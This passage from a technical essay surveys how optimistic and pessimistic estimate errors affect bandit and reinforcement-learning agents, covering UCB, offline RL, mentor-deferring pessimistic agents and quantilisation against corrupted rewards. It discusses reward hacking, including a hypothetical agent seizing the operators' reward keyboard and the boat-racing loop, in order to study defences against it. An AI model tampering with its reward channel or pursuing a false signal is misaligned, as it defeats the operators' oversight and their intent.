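*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows that a population of customers can abandon the better of two products for good, even if each customer buys several times and so might experiment for their own benefit. When rewards are random and each purchase carries a small cost, this happens with positive probability for any fixed number of purchases per customer. If the products instead had fixed qualities, and a customer with two purchases cared only about the better of the two purchases,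 the first customer would try both products and settle which is better.

Knowing how the options relate to each other can keep the agent from getting stuck on a worse one. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when this happens for an agent that starts with a finite list of possible worlds, one of them true. The agent always chooses the option that is best in the world that best fits its data. It can get stuck if the list contains a "decoy", a false world whose best option has the same value in the true world but isn't the best option there.

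For example, suppose the lunch program must choose between two descriptions, one of which is true. In the first, restaurant P is worth 6 and Q is worth 8. In the second, P is worth 6 and Q is worth 4. If the first is true but an early bad meal from Q makes the second fit better, the program orders from P. P's meals average 6, as both descriptions predict, so ordering from P never reveals the mistake. If the second description had put P at 7, P's average of 6 would soon have ruled it out.

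Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, greedy regret grows only logarithmically (by roughly the same amount each time the number of rounds multiplies by ten). With a decoy and one warm-up trial per option, the agent has a positive chance of staying on the wrong option forever. That chance may be tiny, since their lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with the number of options. The standard problems they examine usually have decoys. The exception is when the situation varies enough from round to round, as with a doctor seeing very different patients, that a greedy agent can learn what it needs without deliberately exploring.

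An agent can also benefit from other agents' experiments. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proves that a greedy algorithm's total regret stays below a constant, however long it runs, when it shares data with an algorithm that explores.

### Optimism as a way of exploring

The most widely used remedy for lock-in is to make the agent's estimates too high on purpose. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, does this in proportion to the agent's ignorance. After trying every option at least once, the agent repeats three steps:

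1. For each option, take the average reward so far and add √(η/n), where n is the number of trials of that option and η sets the strength of the optimism.
2. Choose the option with the highest total.
3. Observe the reward and update that option's average and n.

Suppose one option is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, and the agent has tried each 25 times. By chance, the better option has averaged only 0.4 (an average this low has about a 3% chance), while the worse one has averaged 0.5. A greedy agent takes the worse option, and if that average stays near 0.5, it never goes back. With η = 1, the optimistic agent also starts with the worse option, because its average plus bonus is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the better one. But each further trial of the worse option reduces its bonus. After about 75 more trials its total has dropped to 0.6, and the agent returns to the better option.

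A pessimistic rule subtracts √(η/n) instead. The totals start at 0.2 and 0.3. The worse option's total rises towards 0.5 as its penalty shrinks, while the neglected option keeps its full penalty. Banihashem and colleagues prove that pessimistic customers face the same order of lock-in risk as unbiased ones, whether they are slightly or extremely pessimistic.

Fixed optimism isn't enough for very long runs. There is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the better option averages 0.28 over its 25 trials. Its total would then be 0.48, and the agent would never return to it because the worse option's total would never fall that low. UCB therefore makes η grow with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. For a million rounds, η = ln T is about 13.8, and the bonus after 25 trials is 0.74, which would bring the agent back even if all 25 trials had failed.

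The regret guarantee follows in a few steps. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true rewards of the better and worse options, and Δ the difference between them. Suppose every average stays within √(η/n) of the true reward. Then

- the better option's total never falls below μ₁,
- the worse option's total is at most μ₂ + 2√(η/n), because its average may be too high by √(η/n) and the bonus adds the same again, and
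- the agent can choose the worse option only while μ₂ + 2√(η/n) ≥ μ₁, which means while n ≤ 4η/Δ².

Each of those choices loses Δ, so the regret is at most about 4η/Δ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of n rewards differs from its true mean by more than √(η/n) with probability at most 2e^(−2η), which is 2/T² when η = ln T. Summed over two options and up to T trials of each, the probability of at least one such error in a run is at most 4/T. A run with such an error can't lose more than ΔT, so these runs add at most 4Δ to the average regret. The total is at most about (4 ln T)/Δ.

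With Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, this limit is about 276, whereas an agent locked into the worse option loses 200,000. Banihashem and colleagues also show that a minority of optimists can protect everyone from this lock-in. If only a fraction q of the customers are optimistic, the others see their reviews and follow them to the better product, but the part of the limit due to exploration grows by a factor of 1/q.

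In simulations by Nie and colleagues with three options, the best option's observed average stayed too low under greedy choice, but its bias quickly approached zero under a version of UCB. UCB corrects underestimates by returning to options whose averages may be too low.

A simpler form of optimism is to start every estimate high. The agent can do this by treating each uncertain option as if it had already been tried *a* times and succeeded every time. The figures below apply this to the opening example, where the safe option is worth 0.5.

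| Imaginary successes | Chance of abandoning the 0.7 option forever | Average loss from that over 1,000 steps | Average cost of trying the 0.3 option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy) | 43% | 85 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.9% | 16 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.009% | 0.02 | 5.5 |

Each imaginary success multiplies the chance of lock-in by 3/7 and adds only 0.5 to the loss from trying the bad option. If the run were ten times longer, fewer than three more imaginary successes would offset the extra risk.

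Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, establish this pattern for any number of options that pay 0 or 1. They prove that a greedy agent with optimistic starting values eventually settles on a single option. Its regret has two parts, the reward lost by settling on the wrong option and the reward lost through delay in giving up the others. Stronger starting optimism reduces the first part exponentially and increases the second. When the starting optimism is set to the best level for the length of the run, their upper limit on regret grows logarithmically with that length. Below a certain length, the limit is lowest with no optimism.

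This fits the figures for UCB. Over 1,000 rounds with Δ = 0.2, the UCB limit is 138, more than the 85 that the greedy agent lost on average in the opening example. UCB usually does better than its limit, but the comparison shows why exploration may not be worthwhile in a short run. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that greedy agents with well-chosen starting values matched or beat leading exploration methods. Choosing those values is difficult. Their simplest rule requires the true rewards, which the agent is supposed to be learning, though they also test versions that don't. If the starting optimism is fixed, some chance of lock-in always remains, so regret eventually grows in proportion to time.

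### When the feedback is false

All of these results assume that trying an option gives true evidence about it, but evidence that is true when the agent receives it can mislead later. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) studies an option that gives no reward for a long time and then becomes the best one. The agent is ε-greedy, meaning it chooses at random with a small probability ε and is greedy otherwise. Its random trials find the improved option, but the old zeros keep that option's average low, so the agent goes on preferring what is now the worse option. In the worst case, it loses at least T/8 over T rounds. A higher ε shortens the delay, but the extra random choices also lose reward.

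A false reward signal does more lasting damage. Suppose the uncertain option in the opening example is truly worth 0.3, but the signal is 1 with probability 0.7. The agent sees what it would see from a good option. As trials accumulate, its estimate approaches 0.7, and it loses 0.2 in true reward every time it takes the option. This optimistic lock-in lasts as long as the pessimistic kind.

Exploration makes the agent more likely to stay with an overrated option. The chance of abandoning the option is the same as in the table, since the agent sees the same rewards, but here abandoning it would be right. A greedy agent has a 43% chance of doing so through a run of bad luck. With five imaginary successes, that chance falls to 0.6%. UCB's guarantee still holds for the signal, so the agent reliably finds the option with the highest average signal, whatever that option is really worth.

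If the signal instead averages 0.3 for an option worth 0.7, the agent soon drops the option and also loses 0.2 per step. So the two errors cause nearly the same loss when there is one uncertain option and plenty of exploration, but not when there are many options. An agent that explores enough learns the average *signal* of each option and chooses the option with the highest average, which puts it in the same position as an agent choosing once among fixed estimates with the same errors. Optimistic errors are therefore more dangerous again when bad options far outnumber good ones and the errors are independent.

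## Theory: irreversible outcomes and fixed data

An agent can correct an overestimated reward by acting on it, but only if it survives the result and can still change its choice. An agent in a world with traps may not survive, and one that must commit to a policy based on previously collected data learns the result too late. Theorists usually recommend pessimism in both settings.

### Exploring a world with traps

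The guarantee for the UCB rule assumes that an agent loses only that round's reward in a bad trial. If the true rewards of two options differ by 0.2, an agent following the rule may try the worse one up to about 1,380 times in a million rounds. If each of those trials also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, it would have only a 25% chance of surviving all 1,380.

Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes this problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study *asymptotically optimal* agents, which are guaranteed to end up doing as well as possible from wherever they then are, in any environment that a computer could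 simulate. This requirement is weak enough that even an agent stuck in a trap satisfies it, because no agent could do better from there.

They prove that for such an agent, every event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to bring its destruction about, which they call incapacitated. The proof has two steps:

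1. The agent must keep trying everything. Imagine that it has pressed a button 100 times without benefit and gives up. In some possible world, everything so far would have looked the same, but the 101st press would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that never presses again does badly in that world, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of presses.
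2. If one of the things it keeps trying destroys it with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With ε at one in a thousand, the chance falls below 1% after about 4,600 tries.

The proof assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true world brings near-maximal reward forever. An agent that found such a course could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that, for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, the result holds even without this assumption.

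A form of optimism destroys the agent, because the agent must test every hopeful possibility, however unlikely. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

The theorem gives no date for the agent's destruction, which could be very far off if the agent explores rarely. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. If the agent's surroundings become steadily safer, so that the chance of a fatal accident falls towards zero, its destruction becomes inaccessible in the theorem's sense and the agent counts as incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. That seems right for an agent that someone has locked up, but less so for one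 whose designers have removed the hazards.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs every possible world by its probability, explores only while exploring seems worthwhile. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks it 50% likely that the date never comes. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops for good, and it never finds out if the action starts giving rewards at step 1,000. Like Rothschild's seller, it accepts the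 risk of a permanent pessimistic error because removing that risk would mean giving up too much reward.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The other cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. However, only its exploration is safe, because an overestimate can still lead Mentee into a trap when it acts on its own estimates.

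### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the remaining danger by making the agent's own choices pessimistic. Their agent has a list of world-models, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. To choose a policy, the agent

1. takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β,
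2. finds, for each policy, the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and
3. picks the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.

For example, suppose the agent has three models, and its usual action is worth 0.5 under all of them. A new action is worth 0.9 under the first model (90% probable) and the third (2%), but 0.1 under the second (8%). With β = 0.85, only the first model counts, and the agent takes the new action. With β = 0.95, the second model counts too, and the agent keeps to its usual action. The new action's expected value over all three models is 0.836, so the extra caution reduces expected value by 0.336.

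An agent this cautious might never learn that the new action is good, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero. Suppose the agent above draws the first world-model and a mentor who always takes the new action. The mentor would earn 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the agent's worst-case value of 0.5. With a margin drawn evenly from 0 to 2, the agent defers 20% of the time.

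Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are both among the agent's models. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that the agent's models are rich enough to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

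(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world. The number c comes from a twin of the true world, identical until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. The agent initially gives this twin a probability of c × w. Until E happens, no evidence can separate the two worlds, so the twin always keeps the same share of the true world's probability. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models that count, and the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The designers never have to describe E, or even think of it.

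Very strong pessimism may be necessary. If w and c are both one in a thousand, keeping the limit at 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every choice, so that the agent already gives the true world a high probability when it takes over.

The proof works whether E is good or bad. A twin world exists for the first cure of a disease as well as for the first nuclear accident, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave both to the mentor. It avoids optimistic errors about new events by making pessimistic errors about the good ones. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But the guarantee covers only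 matching the mentor's level. If the mentor's policy earns 6 per step and the best possible policy earns 8, the agent could fall 2 short of the best policy at every step, forever, without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on a mentor who won't cause a disaster, and it applies only in the long run, without limiting how much reward the agent loses before then. In general, the calculations are too large for any computer. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep the benefits, but they also cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

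They argue informally that pessimism could also protect against some false reward signals. For example, operators might type in the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, the reward is whatever number someone types. In another, it is the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent values this plan by the worse of the two predictions, which is low because the operators would be unhappy. This works only if the satisfaction model remains probable enough for the agent to consider it. Each time the operators type a high number for work that they would dislike if they understood it, the keyboard model becomes more probable relative to the satisfaction model.

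### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent must find a good policy from existing records, such as a hospital's data on treatments and outcomes. It again chooses once among fixed estimates, but it knows how much data supports each one, so it can lower the least reliable estimates the most.

Buckman and colleagues analyse an agent that does this. For each policy π, let v(π) be its true value and u(π) the largest plausible error in its estimate. The agent lowers each estimate by α × u(π), where α is a pessimism weight from 0 to 1. (When a policy involves a sequence of actions, the agent subtracts a penalty at every step.) With high probability,

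regret ≤ inf over π of { [v(best policy) − v(π)] + (1 + α) × u(π) } + (1 − α) × sup over π of u(π).

This is the general theorem with plausible errors in place of actual ones. Raising α increases the uncertainty in the underestimation term and shrinks the overestimation term. With α = 0, the limit is low only if the data are informative about *every* policy. With α = 1, the overestimation term disappears, and the data need only be informative about one good policy.

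Buckman and colleagues state that the best α generally lies between the two extremes. Their formula doesn't show this. Its limit on regret never rises as α increases, because no policy's uncertainty exceeds the largest uncertainty. But the statement can be true of actual regret. Suppose the lunch program must use old ratings to choose one restaurant permanently.

| Restaurant | True reward | Estimate | Largest plausible error |
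| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 8 |

The program's choice depends on α as follows.

| α | Lowered estimates of A, B and C | Choice | Actual regret | Limit on regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5, 8, 10 | C | 4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 5, 5.6, 5.2 | B | 0 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 5, 4, 2 | A | 2 | 2 |

Full pessimism has the best guarantee here, but moderate pessimism gives the best result. The right degree of pessimism, α, is hard to find because testing different values would require new experience, which this setting rules out.

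### Experiments with fixed data

Buckman and colleagues compared four methods. One imitated the behaviour in the data, and a "naive" one used its estimates without adjusting them. An "uncertainty-aware" method used the penalty described above. The fourth, which they call "proximal", penalised policies for departing from the recorded behaviour, however much data supported the departure. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's, any α of 0.01 or more makes this last penalty strong enough to make the proximal method identical to imitation.

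The first experiments used a small gridworld. In one, each method learned from 2,000 recorded steps, and the policy that collected them was varied from random to optimal. In another, the dataset grew from 1 step to 200,000, collected by a policy that acted optimally half the time and randomly otherwise. The results matched the theory's predictions. The naive method did well on varied data but poorly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, which leaves many situations unrecorded. The uncertainty-aware method did best overall and approached optimal play as the data grew. The proximal method improved somewhat on imitation but did not approach optimal play, because its penalty does not shrink as data is added.

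They then trained neural networks on 500,000 recorded steps from each of four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari video games. They used the proximal method because they knew of no useful way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. The naive method again did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal player. The proximal method imitated good players successfully and improved somewhat on weaker ones. In the game Freeway, though, it barely improved on imitation, even where the naive method learned to play almost perfectly from the data of moderately random players. These experiments support pessimism when the data come from a narrow range of behaviour, but the Freeway result shows that pessimism can also keep an agent from learning all it could from good data.

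Agents that continue to learn can have a similar problem. Many store their past experience, train on it, and then collect more, so the data are fixed during each round of training. Buckman and colleagues suggest that this explains why such agents do badly if they train for too long before collecting more data.

### When pessimism is provably efficient

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives a stronger argument for pessimism. It splits regret into three parts, as Buckman and colleagues do to prove their general theorem, but applies the split to the best option. The first part is then the best option's underestimate, the middle part is still never positive, and the last part is the chosen option's overestimate. The paper calls this last part *spurious correlation*, where a poor option looks good in the data by chance. If the agent lowers every estimate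 by at least its error, no estimate exceeds the truth, so the last part can't be positive either. That leaves the first part, which is at most twice the penalty on the best option. The agent's regret is therefore small whenever the data are informative about the best option, even if they contain little information about the others.

Jin and colleagues extend this to sequences of actions. For linear Markov decision processes, a standard class of problems, they prove that no method can have a worst-case guarantee better than theirs by more than a factor that depends on the size of the problem and the number of steps. Earlier proofs usually required data covering every policy the agent might consider, but theirs does not. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) also avoids this requirement, and shows that a more cautious way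 of updating estimates can, in certain settings, find approximately the best policy among those the data cover.

Jin and colleagues' main condition is that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act. Whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even to mislead the agent, but the recorded rewards must be genuine. Suppose the lunch program's records contain a thousand ratings of 10 for the restaurant that gives vouchers in return. The penalty for scarce data is then tiny, so the pessimistic program chooses that restaurant. The penalty also wouldn't protect an agent that relies on a model of human preferences if the people who supplied the training data consistently favoured something bad.

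### Why optimism can have the same guarantee

Xiao and colleagues found that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case guarantee, which challenges the view that pessimism is best for fixed data. Each of their rules adds α/√n to an option's average, where n is the number of observations of that option and α can be positive, zero or negative. No rule can guarantee a regret much smaller than the value of 1/√n for the least-observed option, and these rules all come close to that limit if the adjustment isn't too large.

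Judged by their worst case, optimistic and pessimistic rules are equally good on fixed data, because the least-observed option may be better or worse than its observed average. Suppose the records contain 10,000 observations of option P, averaging 0.5, and one observation of option Q, also 0.5. If Q is really worth 0.9, a pessimist chooses P and loses 0.4. If Q is really worth 0.1, an optimist chooses Q and loses 0.4.

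No rule can come close to the best possible result in every world, either. Xiao and colleagues show that for each rule there is a world where it loses many times as much as another rule with a good worst-case guarantee, and this multiple has no upper limit as the data grow. By contrast, an agent that keeps learning can use rules that are close to the best possible in every world, at least in the long run.

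Xiao and colleagues need an extra criterion to favour pessimism. They divide the regret in each world by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value there, even for someone who knows which option is best. If P is best, its 10,000 observations give its value to within about 0.01, so the optimist's loss of 0.4 is about forty times the difficulty. If Q is best, its one observation could easily be wrong by 0.4, so the pessimist's loss is about as large as the difficulty. By this measure, the pessimistic rule has nearly the best possible guarantee, while the ratios for the optimistic and neutral rules can be far higher.

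This criterion is lenient in exactly the worlds where pessimism fails, so it is a good standard only if the data can be expected to be informative about the best option. That expectation is reasonable for records of skilled doctors, who probably used the good treatments often. In simulations with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism did best when the records concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did best when the records had very few observations of the good options. For example, an office that has ordered only from the worst restaurants in town should try a new one.

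The three-part split also explains why optimism works better when the agent can keep learning. An optimistic agent, such as one following the UCB rule, has regret of at most twice its uncertainty about the option it *chooses*, and each further trial of that option reduces the uncertainty. With fixed data, the uncertainty does not shrink after the agent chooses.

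## Theory: satisficing, quantilising and expected-utility maximising

Nearly all the agents discussed so far choose the option with the highest estimate, sometimes after raising or lowering uncertain estimates. A different decision rule can make optimistic errors less harmful, as Christiano's commenters suspected.

The best-known alternative is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the mid-1950s to describe how people decide when they lack the information and time to find the best option. They look at options one at a time and take the first that reaches an *aspiration level*, which they lower if nothing reaches it and raise if good options are easy to find. When the options come up in random order, taking the first acceptable one is the same as choosing at random among all the acceptable ones.

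### The same errors under two rules

In the earlier example, with ten good options worth 1 and 990 bad ones worth 0, a maximiser chose badly 90% of the time when each estimate had a 1% chance of being 2 too high. A satisficer that accepts any estimate of 1 or more would accept the ten good options and about ten bad ones with inflated estimates, so it chooses a bad one about 48% of the time.

Pessimistic errors almost never mislead either agent. Satisficing roughly halves the harm from optimistic errors here, but optimistic errors remain far more harmful than pessimistic ones.

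With 500 good options and 500 bad ones, the maximiser does slightly better than the satisficer, because overrated good options still rank above overrated bad ones. Many real faults don't preserve this order. A sensor stuck at its maximum gives the same reading whatever is in front of it. If every faulty estimate is 3, the maximiser picks at random among the options with faulty estimates, half of which are bad.

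| Good options | Effect of an error | Maximiser chooses badly | Satisficer chooses badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Adds 2 | 90% | 48% |
| 500 | Adds 2 | 0.65% | 1% |
| 10 | Estimate reads 3 | 99% | 48% |
| 500 | Estimate reads 3 | 50% | 1% |

The satisficer's results are the same for both kinds of fault because its choices do not depend on how far an estimate exceeds 1.

The satisficer still needs a sensible threshold, because if the threshold is higher than the true value of every option, only overrated options can pass. In the first row, raising it from 1 to 2 excludes every correctly rated good option. Of the options that still pass, 99% are bad, so this satisficer does worse than the maximiser.

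The commenter asked when satisficing would beat maximising, and the earlier examples of the two kinds of world they described give an answer. In the world with 990 safe options worth 1 and ten very damaging shortcuts, the maximiser's average regret was about 95. A satisficer that accepts anything rated 1 or more will rarely pick a shortcut, even when the estimate hides the damage, because the 990 safe options pass too. Its average regret is about 0.1. In the world with one option worth 100 and 999 worth 1, the same satisficer finds the great option one time in a thousand and loses about 99 on average, even if every estimate is right. The maximiser lost about 1. Satisficing is therefore a good defence when many options are acceptable and the main danger is a rare disaster, but a poor one when most of the value is in a single option.

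### A satisficer that keeps learning

When feedback is accurate, an aspiration level can also protect an agent from lock-in. Suppose two options each give a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.7 for one option and 0.3 for the other. The agent's aspiration level is an average reward of at least 0.5, so it stays with an option until failures outnumber successes, then switches to the other and restarts its count.

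Each visit to the worse option lasts 2.5 trials on average (1 divided by the average drift of 0.4) and falls 0.2 short of the target per trial, so it adds 0.5 to the total shortfall. Each time the agent switches to the better option, it has a 4/7 chance of staying forever. An agent that starts with the worse option therefore visits it 7/4 times on average, and its total shortfall is about 0.9, however long it runs. By comparison, the regret bound for the optimistic UCB rule grows with the logarithm of time. The satisficer does so well because the target gives it information about what is achievable. A greedy agent that has wrongly abandoned the better option can't tell that the other one is poor, but the satisficer can detect that it averages less than 0.5 and switch back.

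The guarantee covers only the shortfall from the target. If there were a third option worth 0.9 that the agent had underrated, an agent that had settled on the 0.7 option would lose 0.2 per step forever, because a satisficer that stops searching never corrects its pessimistic errors. If the target were 0.8 and only the original two options existed, the agent would never settle.

False signals, however, can put bad options above the target, and the agent can then settle on one of them just as it would on a good one. When it has many options to search, its chance of settling on a bad one depends on how many bad and good options score above the target, as in the table.

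### Knowing how the errors arise

The maximiser in the table treats each estimate as the true reward. An ideal expected-utility maximiser would treat the estimates as evidence and choose the option with the highest expected *true* reward. In the first row of the table, an agent that knew how errors arise would know that an option with an estimate of 2 must be bad, since a good option's estimate is either 1 or 3. It would avoid the options with estimates of 2 and choose well every time. When every faulty estimate is 3, it would prefer an option with an estimate of 1, because that option is certainly good.

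This doesn't work if errors make bad options look exactly like good ones. Suppose each optimistic error adds 1 instead of 2. The options with a learned reward of 1 now include about ten good ones and about ten overrated bad ones. An option with a learned reward of 2 must be an overrated good one, so the agent can safely choose it, but one exists only about 10% of the time. Otherwise the agent has to guess. Overall, it chooses a bad option about 44% of the time, the same as the naive maximiser.

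Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse applies the same idea to errors of all sizes. When the true rewards and the errors are both normally distributed,

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and τ is the standard deviation of true rewards around the prior mean. A noisy estimate has a small α, so the correction moves it most of the way to the prior mean.

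In the lunch program example, suppose restaurants average 5 with a τ of 1. One restaurant has an estimate of 7.5 with a σ of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 9 with a σ of 2. The first has an α of 0.8 and a corrected estimate of 7. The second has an α of 0.2 and a corrected estimate of 5.8. The program now chooses the first, although the second has the higher raw estimate.

The correction depends on an accurate prior. In an earlier example, an agent chose between one option known to be worth 3 and 1,000 worthless ones, whose values it estimated with a standard error of 1. It picked a worthless one 74% of the time. The results below show what happens if the agent uses the correct prior mean of 0 but expects the true rewards to vary when they don't.

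| τ the agent assumes | α | Estimate needed to beat the good option | Chance of choosing a worthless option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | One in a million |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.75 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.33 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.03 | 71% |

A moderately wrong prior still removes almost all the harm, but one that allows for very large rewards removes almost none. A prior that is too narrow overcorrects optimistic errors and creates pessimistic ones. If one of the uncertain options were really worth 10 and the agent assumed a τ of 0.5, α would be 0.2. An accurate estimate of 10 would shrink to 2, and the agent would choose the option worth 3.

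An agent can learn a better prior by comparing its past estimates with the true reward, provided that it eventually sees that reward. It cannot make this comparison if it only ever sees a signal that may be false.

### Two false signals among many

Everitt and colleagues study exactly this problem. Since no policy can guarantee much when the signal may be wrong in any way at all, they add assumptions that should make the task easy:

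- The signal is false in at most m of the n situations the agent can be in.
- The agent can get to any situation and stay there.
- Good situations are plentiful. On a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a tenth of them are worth less than 0.1, no more than half are worth less than 0.5, and so on.

The paper considers two agents, one that maximises the signal and a Bayesian one that maximises the expected true reward, treating the signal only as evidence. It proves that two false signals are enough to give both agents a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, almost the highest possible.

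For example, suppose there are 100 situations with signals of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The agent explores them all and settles where the signal is 1. But that situation is really worth 0.01, and the one with a signal of 0.01 is worth 1, so the agent loses 0.99 on every step.

The construction uses one optimistic error and one pessimistic error, and the optimistic one causes almost all the loss. If the pessimistic error were removed, the best situation would be worth 0.99 and the agent would still lose 0.98 per step. With only the pessimistic error, the agent would settle in a situation whose true value is 1 and lose nothing.

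The Bayesian agent fails because it can't tell which signals are false. Even after it has seen them all, there is a possible world that produces the same signals but where the situation it rates highest is nearly worthless. More experience doesn't help, since the agent sees each situation's reward only by being there. This is a worst-case result, so a Bayesian agent whose prior correctly makes such worlds unlikely could still do well on average. The agent that knew to ignore estimates of 2 had such a prior. The theorem shows how badly an agent can do when its prior is wrong and its experience never corrects it.

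### Choosing at random among high signals

Everitt and colleagues propose, as a remedy, an agent that explores every situation, picks one at random from those whose signal is at least δ, and stays in it. They call it a quantilising agent, but because its threshold is fixed, it is also a satisficer that chooses at random.

Their guarantee takes three steps:

1. Because good situations are plentiful, at least (1 − δ)n of them pass the threshold.
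2. At most m of those have a false signal, so the agent picks one with a true signal with a probability of at least 1 − m/[(1 − δ)n].
3. If the signal is true, the agent gets at least δ per step.

A high δ raises the reward from a good pick but leaves fewer good situations to outnumber the false ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which gives a long-run regret per step of at most

1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

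With two false signals among 100 situations, this limit is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the two maximising agents. If one signal in a thousand is false, the limit is about 0.06. The guarantee depends on good situations being plentiful, which is why so much harm remained under satisficing in the world with ten good options and 990 bad ones.

Randomising can help even when false signals fall on situations at random. In the 1,000-option world, the errors fall at random but all raise the estimate, so the maximiser still picks the options with errors and random choice still helps. Everitt and colleagues' claim that randomising would achieve nothing in such cases is therefore too strong, though it holds if false signals are no more likely to be high than true ones.

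The agent also has to randomise over situations rather than actions. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good situation with a true signal just below 1, and all the other actions lead to a worthless situation with a false signal of 1. An agent using a common exploration method, which adds randomness to its choice of action, spends nearly all its time in the worthless situation because so many actions lead there. An agent that chooses randomly between the two situations is in the good one half the time.

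A test of the idea used a small grid where one tile gave a signal of 1 but was worth nothing. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning, a standard method, learns the long-run value of each action and, in this test, acted randomly 10% of the time. Softmax Q-learning chooses higher-valued actions more often but keeps trying the others. The table gives the average true reward per step.

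| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the false tile, and adding goal tiles didn't help. Choosing uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the false one would give averages of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The quantilising agent came close to these averages with two or four goal tiles, but did much worse with one at the two higher thresholds. Its results varied widely from run to run because each run tended to end on either a goal tile or the false one.

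In the boat-racing game, the lagoon loop scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that a quantilising agent could give up about 20% of the score and choose from a large range of winning routes. For problems like this one, where the agent can't stay in one good situation, their version of quantilisation has to estimate the value of every possible policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

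### Checking a signal from elsewhere

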